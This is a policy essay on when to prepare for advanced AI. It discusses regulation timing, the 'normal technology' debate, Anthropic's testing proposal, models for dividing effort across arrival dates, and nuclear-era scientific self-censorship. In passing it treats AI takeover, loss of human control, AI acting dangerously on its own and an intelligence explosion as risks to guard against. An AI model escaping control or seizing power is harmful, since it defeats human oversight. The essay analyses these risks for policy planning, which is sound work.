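Superintelligence looks harder to regulate. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators struggle most with newly discovered ways of causing harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond, and broad, loosely defined capabilities. Advanced AI has all of these features. A handful of companies train the strongest models, which makes control somewhat easier, as it did with nuclear plants. But regulating late works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. A government can require cleaner cars after older ones have polluted the air, but it would not be able to correct its mistake after losing control of a superintelligence.

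### What premature rules can cost

An early rule may target the wrong danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the company has repeatedly seen this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. When a list of requirements for future models is fixed in advance, he writes, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

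Early policy can also protect existing businesses. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* examines the case of biofuels, which governments wanted to steer towards sustainability. The evidence on whether biofuels were sustainable remained inconclusive, which kept governments from adjusting their policies. Existing industries, including sugar producers, gained firm control over production and over how people saw its benefits. Failing to revise the policy did as much harm as introducing it early. With AI, a costly licensing system could similarly favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing staff that new firms can't.

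The hardest loss to measure is research that nobody does. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* points out that people can often reduce uncertainty about a new technology only by introducing it into society. A rule that prevents its use can therefore keep them from learning whether the rule was necessary. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, nobody could have counted the services they prevented.

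These drawbacks are much smaller for some preparations than for others. Training officials or funding research on how to test models puts few limits on what anyone may build. Banning a kind of model limits what people may build, and if the ban is a mistake, its supporters may be reluctant to admit it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known recent case against drastic early measures. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which people took decades to put to full use, and they expect AI to transform society over decades too.

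Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates the difference. A company that trains a better language model has made an invention. Turning the model into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Better models may appear every few months, but firms still have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies will have time to see most effects coming and adapt to them.

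Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what effects AI will have. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that policymakers should respond nimbly to surprises instead of trusting predictions or trying to prevent every harm. They call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. They also want governments to gather better evidence to reduce uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

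Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about much of the economy, where AI's effects are still small. But software has changed faster. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, and Amodei says that four years earlier it could barely write one coherent line.

Slow diffusion also gives no protection against people who can use AI without waiting for others to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this about attackers in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A criminal can use a powerful hacking tool, and an AI company can use its own model to do AI research, without first persuading other organisations to adopt AI or reorganise around it. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside one company while most other businesses were still working out how to use last year's models.

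### The replies, and what resilience requires

The blogger oliviahelens accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably close to right about jobs in 2035, but thinks they are answering the wrong question. The blogger argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and that gradual effects at the start would not show that it was continuous with past technologies. This reply identifies a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but doesn't show that AI will be more transformative. The blogger also thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be right for a different reason, which is that countries should not slow down their defences because AI is not normal.

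The journalist Derek Thompson likewise accepted that AI had been slow to affect jobs, but thought its risks justified "extraordinary" government action. Companies can't predict what dangerous abilities a new model will have, and he thought governments might need to stop them from releasing some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such action typically restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule it out, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they would require.

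Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on access can last. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and it succeeded as far as it did partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The main techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, governments would have to control more and more of what people may publish or build.

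Security researchers have dealt with a somewhat similar problem. For years they have had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download many of these tools. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a period when teenagers could knock major websites offline.

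To guard against attacks that use AI, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help whether the attacker had a superintelligence, an ordinary chatbot or no AI at all. But somebody has to pay for them, install them and train people to use them before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have done too little of this work, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate and partly because putting the burden on AI companies is politically easier.

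Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore wait before restricting models but start strengthening defences now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse could support most of those defences. The two pairs disagree more about how much a few months matter. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on access may delay the spread of an ability by only a few months, so resilience should come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a few months could be decisive if progress becomes fast enough.

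They also differ over whether there will be time to recover. Resilience works when a society can survive an attack and learn from it, so it would help little in the scenario Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe, where the harm grows in a single leap. Experience with computer security doesn't settle whether there will be time, because no attacker in that field has been more capable than all of the defenders.

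### A company that waited for evidence

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic chose not to push for detailed safety rules in 2023 and 2024, even though it already thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. The company did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Amodei thought laws written then could easily impose pointless work and miss the main risks, so he had mixed feelings about a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

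Early action also had little political support, because policymakers looked at what AI could do at the time and saw something like another consumer app. Anthropic therefore supported measures that would keep options open or reveal more about the danger, such as limits on chip exports and data on jobs. In 2025 and early 2026 it backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, so that lawmakers can use the evidence to write more precise rules later.

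Amodei now thinks the evidence exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities posed risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps AI that acts dangerously on its own.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants the government to treat the strongest models somewhat like aircraft. Independent experts would test them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposal as a move beyond transparency to binding regulation. Amodei worries that the early steps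 governments are taking are at least a year behind the technology.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals, because it sells the kind of model it wants the government to regulate. It said it would put substantial money behind them. Strict testing would cost Anthropic money, but it could cost smaller competitors proportionally more, and limits on chip exports hold back its Chinese rivals. Anthropic's earlier preference for transparency also suited its interests, since disclosure costs less than a blocked release. The investor David Sacks mocked the newer proposal as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

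Collingridge accepted that experts may argue for a cause, provided that others can examine their evidence. As a warning, he described how one scientist dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and how that scientist's findings led officials to set the wrong safe limit for exposure. AI companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone outside, so lawmakers need independent testers whether or not they trust Amodei.

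His account gives some support to waiting. By 2026 Anthropic could name four areas to test and point to a real model with dangerous abilities. Nobody can know how a law passed in 2023 would have worked, because no such law was in force, but it might have missed cybersecurity, where the danger first became undeniable, and required expensive paperwork instead.

But biological weapons and loss of control, two of the four areas on the new list, were already among Anthropic's concerns in 2023 and 2024. For those two, waiting seems to have done more to improve the tests and the political conditions than to identify the risks. The evidence Amodei treats as decisive also came from a model his own company built, and he doesn't credit the transparency laws with producing it.

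The strongest evidence against waiting is how long legislation takes compared with how soon very powerful AI may arrive. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI, is likely within a year or two if current trends continue. If both estimates are right, a Congress that began work only after seeing Mythos Preview would probably finish too late. A government can shorten the delay by hiring experts, paying for testing laboratories and creating the legal power to block a release before it knows exactly which tests a model should have to pass. The transparency laws that Anthropic supported did only a small part of this.

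Late action can also be abrupt. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, shortly after Amodei published the essay. The order came from the executive branch and applied to one company's products, much like the extraordinary measures Kapoor and Narayanan warned about the month before.

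Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules than the ones he proposes. But he advises against acting before the evidence supports it, and wants governments to prepare to respond faster while they deal with today's emerging dangers. That is close to the approach he says left policy at least a year behind. It could work better a second time if lawmakers put the testers and legal powers in place before the next danger appears.

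## How should effort be divided between an early and a late arrival?

A researcher who spends 2027 on safety methods for today's language models may do a lot of good if superintelligence arrives in 2029. If it arrives in 2045 and works on different principles, most of the work from 2027 may be useless, and the researcher might have done more good by training students. Nobody can rule out either date, so people who want to prepare have to decide how to divide their effort between them.

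### When a year of work is worth most

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when a given amount of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. One consideration, which he calls nearsightedness, favours working late, because people see a distant danger less clearly than a close one. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, only to find that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy needed the attention more. She would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed. AI's history since then supports him. In 2026 Ord noted that nine years earlier there had been no large language models and no transformers (the design behind them). Anyone who had tailored safety methods to the leading systems of 2014 would probably have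 had to start again.

Other considerations favour working early. Ord calls one of them course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year it takes to discover this adds more people with the wrong training. Self-improvement is also most useful early, because someone who takes a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it.

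Some early work also produces more work later, which Ord calls growth. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. He thought an hour spent recruiting people could well lead to a hundred hours of work. But recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

The last consideration is serial depth, meaning that some work has stages people must finish in order. Even with more builders, a construction crew can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure about serial depth because the business examples he knew of took only a couple of years.

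He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These figures were guesses. Respondents to a survey at the time expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so he advised people to concentrate first on recruiting and setting direction, and then on flexible resources such as money and political influence. He advised leaving most technical work until the danger was closer, except for research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect or keep supporters interested.

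The same reasoning leads to different advice when the date is closer. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is now 2038, so following his 2014 schedule would mean doing much more technical work today.

### Why early work on a hard problem counts for more

Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is another reason to do technical work now. Only people working today can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have a chance to help prepare for a late one. A year of work aimed at an early arrival therefore adds to a smaller total. How much that matters depends on how quickly the value of additional work falls as the total grows.

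In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that returns on such problems are often roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. Writing down a concrete description of human values is one such problem, because nobody can estimate its cost even to the nearest factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but planners can estimate the cost.

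Cotton-Barratt assumes that such a problem has a hidden threshold. People solve it once they have done enough work, and less than that achieves nothing. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, and every order of magnitude in between is equally likely, then the chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose the threshold is between 10 and 100,000 years of one researcher's time. Going from 10 years to 20 adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 50,000 to 100,000. One more year adds about

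1 / (z × ln(y/x)),

which is ten times as much after 100 years of work as after 1,000.

This is a rough rule for people who know very little about a problem, and it fails when they know more. For example, an inspectorate that needs 50 inspectors before it can inspect anything gains almost nothing from the first five. The rule therefore works better for research than for staffing an office or building a laboratory.

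### Two models of where extra work does most good

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this rule to compare two scenarios. In the early one, S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the late one, L, it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value v of an extra unit of work on either scenario is the probability p that the scenario happens, multiplied by the chance m that the extra unit solves the safety problem:

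v = p × m.

With logarithmic returns, m is proportional to n/r. Here r is all the work people will do on the problem before they need the answer, and n is how relevant today's work will be, which allows for nearsightedness. Dividing the value for the early scenario by the value for the late one gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each ratio. Their median guesses were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. The result is

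0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

An extra unit of work aimed at the early scenario was therefore worth about three times as much as one aimed at the late scenario, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

Under the equation, moving work from the late scenario to the early one stops helping when the two values are equal, which happens when r(S)/r(L) is 0.22 × 1.5, or about a third. On these guesses, the early scenario should get about a third as much work as the late one over the whole period, but the researchers expected it to get only a tenth.

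This direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model that makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work at a steady exponential rate. Let h be all the work anyone has done on a problem so far. One extra unit raises that total by a fraction 1/h, and because everything grows at the same rate, the total stays higher by that fraction at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so the deadline no longer matters. The researchers guessed that three times as much past work had gone into the late problem as into the early one, which gives

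v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

In this model, work on the late scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions unrealistic and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded only that neither scenario was worth vastly more than the other, and that the early one might be getting too little attention.

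Even that result depends on a few guesses from 2015, eight for the probability ratio and five for each of the other inputs. Guesses for the probability ratio ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, and guesses about how much more work the late scenario would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. In the direct model, combining the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

### The same calculations with forecasts from 2026

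The probability ratio is the easiest input to update. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put about a 40 percent chance on AGI before 2050 and about the same on its arrival between 2050 and 2100, so the ratio is now about 1. Purely as an illustration, keep the other guesses from 2015. The direct model then gives

1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15,

and the growth model gives

1 × 3 = 3.

Both models now favour the early scenario. With the other inputs unchanged, the growth model favours it whenever it is more than a third as likely as the late one. Kokotajlo, Ord, Erdil and the expert panel all put the odds well above that.

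But the other inputs have probably changed too. Ord thinks AI risk professionals already hedge strongly against an early arrival, and may even be betting on one. If they have done three times as much work on the early problem as on the late one, the growth model gives 1 × 1/3, or 0.33, which favours the late scenario again. The right division therefore depends on other people's work as well as on the date. Finding out what they are doing should be easier than predicting AGI. Cotton-Barratt recommended more work on estimating all these inputs.

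### Will a programme be ready in time?

The models compare kinds of work, but a government also has to decide when to start a particular programme. Let F(t) be the probability that AI has arrived by time t. A programme that starts at time s and takes k years is ready in time with probability

1 − F(s + k).

(People preparing for quantum computers use a related comparison, Mosca's inequality.)

Ord broke down Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gave a 28 percent chance that AI matching top human experts would arrive during the current term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after and 24 percent after that.

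| Programme | Ready by | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| Starts now and finishes within the current term | January 2029 | 72% |
| Starts in January 2029 and takes four years | January 2033 | 37% |
| Starts in January 2033 and takes four years | January 2037 | 24% |

Delaying the programme until the next presidency lowers its chance of being useful by 35 percentage points, or nearly half. Waiting another term lowers it by 13 more. The first delay has the larger effect because so much of the probability of superintelligence arriving falls in the next few years.

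These shares soon went out of date. Two weeks after Ord published them, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts would arrive before 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed development. On those figures, a programme ready in January 2029 has at best a 35 to 65 percent chance of being in time, and somewhat less if we include the chance that such AI arrives during 2028.

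A government that believes these forecasts has good reason to choose programmes it can finish quickly, even if they are less thorough. But the calculation treats a programme as worthless until it is finished, which undervalues some of them. A half-staffed testing laboratory, for example, may still catch a dangerous model. The government might also try to gain time. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow the development of the strongest models, and Bostrom has modelled when such a delay would be worthwhile.

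### Keeping some long projects

In his 2026 essay, Ord advises governments, universities and civil society to do more to hedge against an early arrival. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord also warns against preparing only for an early arrival. By 2035 the United States will have another president and perhaps other leading AI companies. China may have taken the lead in chips after 13 years of export controls, and AI may have pushed unemployment above 10 percent. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies could be worthless by then, but slow projects could have achieved a great deal. For example, in 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years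 later it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord first heard of AI governance about ten years ago, one researcher was trying to found the field. It now employs hundreds of people.

Ord takes writing a book as an example. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have with no deadline, and is still the better choice if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as a project with immediate results. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to 10 years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first. He adds that AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work on them more valuable today.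 He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing a long project too late.

Shorter forecasts weaken the case for the book. Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026 put about half the probability within five years, so the book would keep about half its value and would have to be twice as good as the quick project. On the November figures from Lifland and colleagues, the book would keep at most 35 to 65 percent of its value after the first 14 months, with nearly four years still to go, so it would have to be at least one and a half to three times as good.

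Even if a forecast's median date is early, the chance of a much later arrival can leave room for slow work. In August, Lifland and colleagues each forecast when AI could replace a leading company's programmers, a much lower bar than superintelligence. Kokotajlo was 90 percent confident that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he did not reach 90 percent confidence until October 2070. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project due in 2031 would almost certainly finish after such AI arrived. On Lifland's, it had a fair chance of finishing first, perhaps by decades. All of the group's forecasts have since moved earlier.

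Todd found that most recent forecasts of AI were too slow, so anyone choosing a long project should probably check whether it would still be worthwhile if superintelligence arrived sooner than they expect. Projects that produce something useful along the way do best by this measure. For example, a doctoral student who publishes a good test for dangerous AI behaviour in the first year has helped even if superintelligence arrives before the thesis is finished.

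### Different people, different dates

The best date to prepare for also depends on what someone has to offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Which one to prepare for depends on how likely each is and how much good a person could do if it happened. The note compares only the second factor, which it calls leverage.

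When the goal is to prevent AI from taking over, leverage is the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. One contributor estimated that such a future would be worth 29 percent more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, and another estimated 54 percent more, largely because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario, before accounting for how likely each scenario is.

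Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet that condition. They matter most if AI comes early, when there would be no time to train others. Funders probably don't meet it, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. Forethought tentatively recommends that people who want a better future after a takeover has been avoided, for instance by preventing coups, focus on the 2045 scenario.

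The estimates behind this advice are very uncertain. The two contributors' values for the 2027 scenario differ almost fivefold, and they admit that on another day they might easily have ranked 2027 above 2035. The advice about funders is better supported, since it rests on limits to how quickly organisations can hire people and start projects. Those limits also mean that a funder who believes the November forecasts can't make up for lost time just by spending more.

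### The costs of preparing too much and too little

A common argument for hedging against an early arrival is that preparing too little does much more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have trained experts and built testing laboratories earlier than necessary, but both would still be useful. But early preparation also uses money and attention that could go to present problems, and premature rules can hinder the use of AI for defence. People tend to underrate these losses because they are slow and widely spread, while a catastrophe is vivid.

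Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument can justify almost any level of spending if taken far enough. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A programme that makes it less likely by one chance in 100,000 is then worth $1 billion. No one can measure such a small change in probability, so supporters of any programme that costs less than $1 billion can claim that it is worth the money. They can justify even more spending by describing a worse catastrophe.

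The argument can also support opposite policies. One official might want to slow American AI development to avoid losing control of AI, while another wants to speed it up so that China doesn't build superintelligence first. Both can say they are preventing a catastrophe, so the size of the loss can't settle their disagreement. They need evidence about how much each policy would reduce one risk and increase the other.

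The argument holds up better if it is limited to measures that are cheap, plausibly effective and harmless if the date turns out to be wrong. For these, some waste is acceptable. Sarma and colleagues themselves apply this reasoning to testing models before release. They think being surprised by a dangerous ability would be substantially worse than building the means to test for it earlier than needed.

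For everything else, they recommend asking how much a policy depends on the date. The table combines their examples with some from Forethought.

| Measure | Arrival it suits |
|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI, systems for tracking its abilities, and forums for international coordination | Any |
| Strict safety requirements in the near future | Early |
| Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques | Early |
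| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before changing workforce policy | Late |
| Interesting school and university students in AI safety | Late |
| Supporting candidates for junior political office | Late |
| Building an AI safety community in China | Late |

Officials who choose a measure that suits only one kind of arrival should state the date they are assuming and agree on when to review it. Sarma and colleagues would also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should take effect when a model first shows a dangerous ability, even if the model isn't on sale yet. Research funding and training should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting them wastes money. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear, but retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to build them in advance.

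Even the measures in the first row, which suit any arrival date, help only once they are ready. A testing laboratory that opens in 2030 would be too late for an AI that arrives in 2028. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right, and they advise starting immediately with whatever people can do quickly. A government following this advice might send a few experts to an existing testing body now while it drafts the law for a permanent agency.

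## Did scientists' early warnings and self-imposed limits work?

Physicists in the 1930s and biologists in the 1970s tried to limit their own research before anyone had shown it was dangerous. People who want AI researchers to do the same often cite these cases. As with any preparation, it matters whether the limits were in place before the danger arrived, whether scientists kept to them, and whether they improved the outcome.

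### Leo Szilard's early idea

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled from the Nazis to England, thought of a way to release the energy inside atoms. If a neutron hit an atom and made it give off two neutrons, those could hit two more atoms, and so on in a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and warned the British government that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. By 1936 the War Office had agreed to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts.

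Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. *Scientists with a secret*, by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart, describes it as an attempt to control how others used his work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the researcher Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that Szilard mainly hoped to interest the British military and get money for experiments, neither of which he managed to do.

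Szilard's colleagues had good reasons to doubt him. The patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and many of its details were wrong. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". Szilard eventually lost faith in the idea too, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, which was the process he had been looking for. Szilard had thought about chain reactions for longer than anyone else, but he didn't see how close the discovery was.

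But those years of thought did help him react quickly. In 1935 he had already proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

### The failed appeal to Paris

When Szilard heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms had been split, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent isn't remote if it means people may die. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unproven possibility, while Szilard thought it meant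 assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was likely to make the same measurements as the Americans. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to send a cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later and didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the plan, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need.

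The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy was possible, and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

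Joliot-Curie's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the key result. In fact, the service had reported a different, harmless result. The French scientists also believed in open science, and they feared that rivals would publish first, leaving them struggling to raise money for developing nuclear power. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more credible. The group also expected a bomb to take many years, if it was possible at all.

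In a paper published on 22 April, they estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists wrote to their education ministry and war office, a British physicist warned his own government, and both countries began official research.

### Censorship by physicists, from 1940

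Szilard kept trying after this failure. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce what is now called plutonium, which turned out to be an easier route to a bomb. When he asked a government committee to organise secrecy, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

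In June 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and showed sensitive ones only to a small group. Breit promised authors that they would eventually get credit for withheld papers from the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. As the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

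The limits were in place five years before the first bomb, and American physicists kept to them. Their effect on the war is harder to judge, but Weart, writing in 1976, thought the limits might have changed its course. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few, and the head of their department persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German physicists measured much higher absorption in graphite, a form of carbon, and gave up on it. They turned to heavy water but never got enough of it.

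*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) has since weakened this argument. It recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data, in millibarns, a unit of how readily atoms absorb neutrons. A German physicist had calculated in 1940 that carbon above 7.8 would be useless. The purest graphite that Germany could make in quantity came out at 7.7, just under that limit. The best American graphite came out at 4.1, mainly because a Pennsylvania company had found an unusually pure raw material.

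The Germans would also have learned little from Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 millibarns, the value that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, had predicted in 1939. They might have suspected impurities sooner if they had known it, but another German physicist found boron, the impurity responsible, in April 1941. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in 1942, and it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

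One important result still got out in June 1940, just before Breit's system took hold, when two physicists at Berkeley published work on the first step towards plutonium without realising its importance for weapons. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) write in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that this work corrected a German physicist's mistaken idea about which new element might make a bomb. They estimate that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive programme by about the middle of that year. It never started one. German scientists never properly worked out how a bomb would function, and the whole nuclear effort cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

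The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, reaches a similar conclusion in *New report* (2015), its summary of the study Grace did for it. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. But they may have made little difference to what actually happened, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. In 1940 nobody in America knew that Germany would fail, so hiding the results was still a sensible precaution.

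The secrecy also had unintended effects. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. Breit's committee also gave way to government and then military secrecy. Wellerstein told Grace that these lasting institutions of secrecy were the most important result of Szilard's campaign, and that the people who built them had expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

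Szilard is better known for the letter to President Roosevelt that he and Albert Einstein prepared in 1939. It led to a small research committee, but Wellerstein doubts that it sped up the bomb. The decisive push came in 1941, when British scientists convinced American officials that a bomb was feasible. American scientists began the work mainly because they feared a German bomb, but the programme they were racing against did not exist. An official who wants to speed up AI development because a rival country may get superintelligence first could make the same mistake.

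### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly ready. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) tried to change how the United States would use it. The seven scientists, including Szilard, worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. They argued that secrecy could protect the country for only a few years because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

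The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, unless there was an international agreement. A surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less likely to trust America's promises, so the report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If countries reached an agreement, international inspectors could ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. If an agreement looked unlikely, the scientists thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because keeping the bomb secret for longer would delay the race and let the United States extend its lead.

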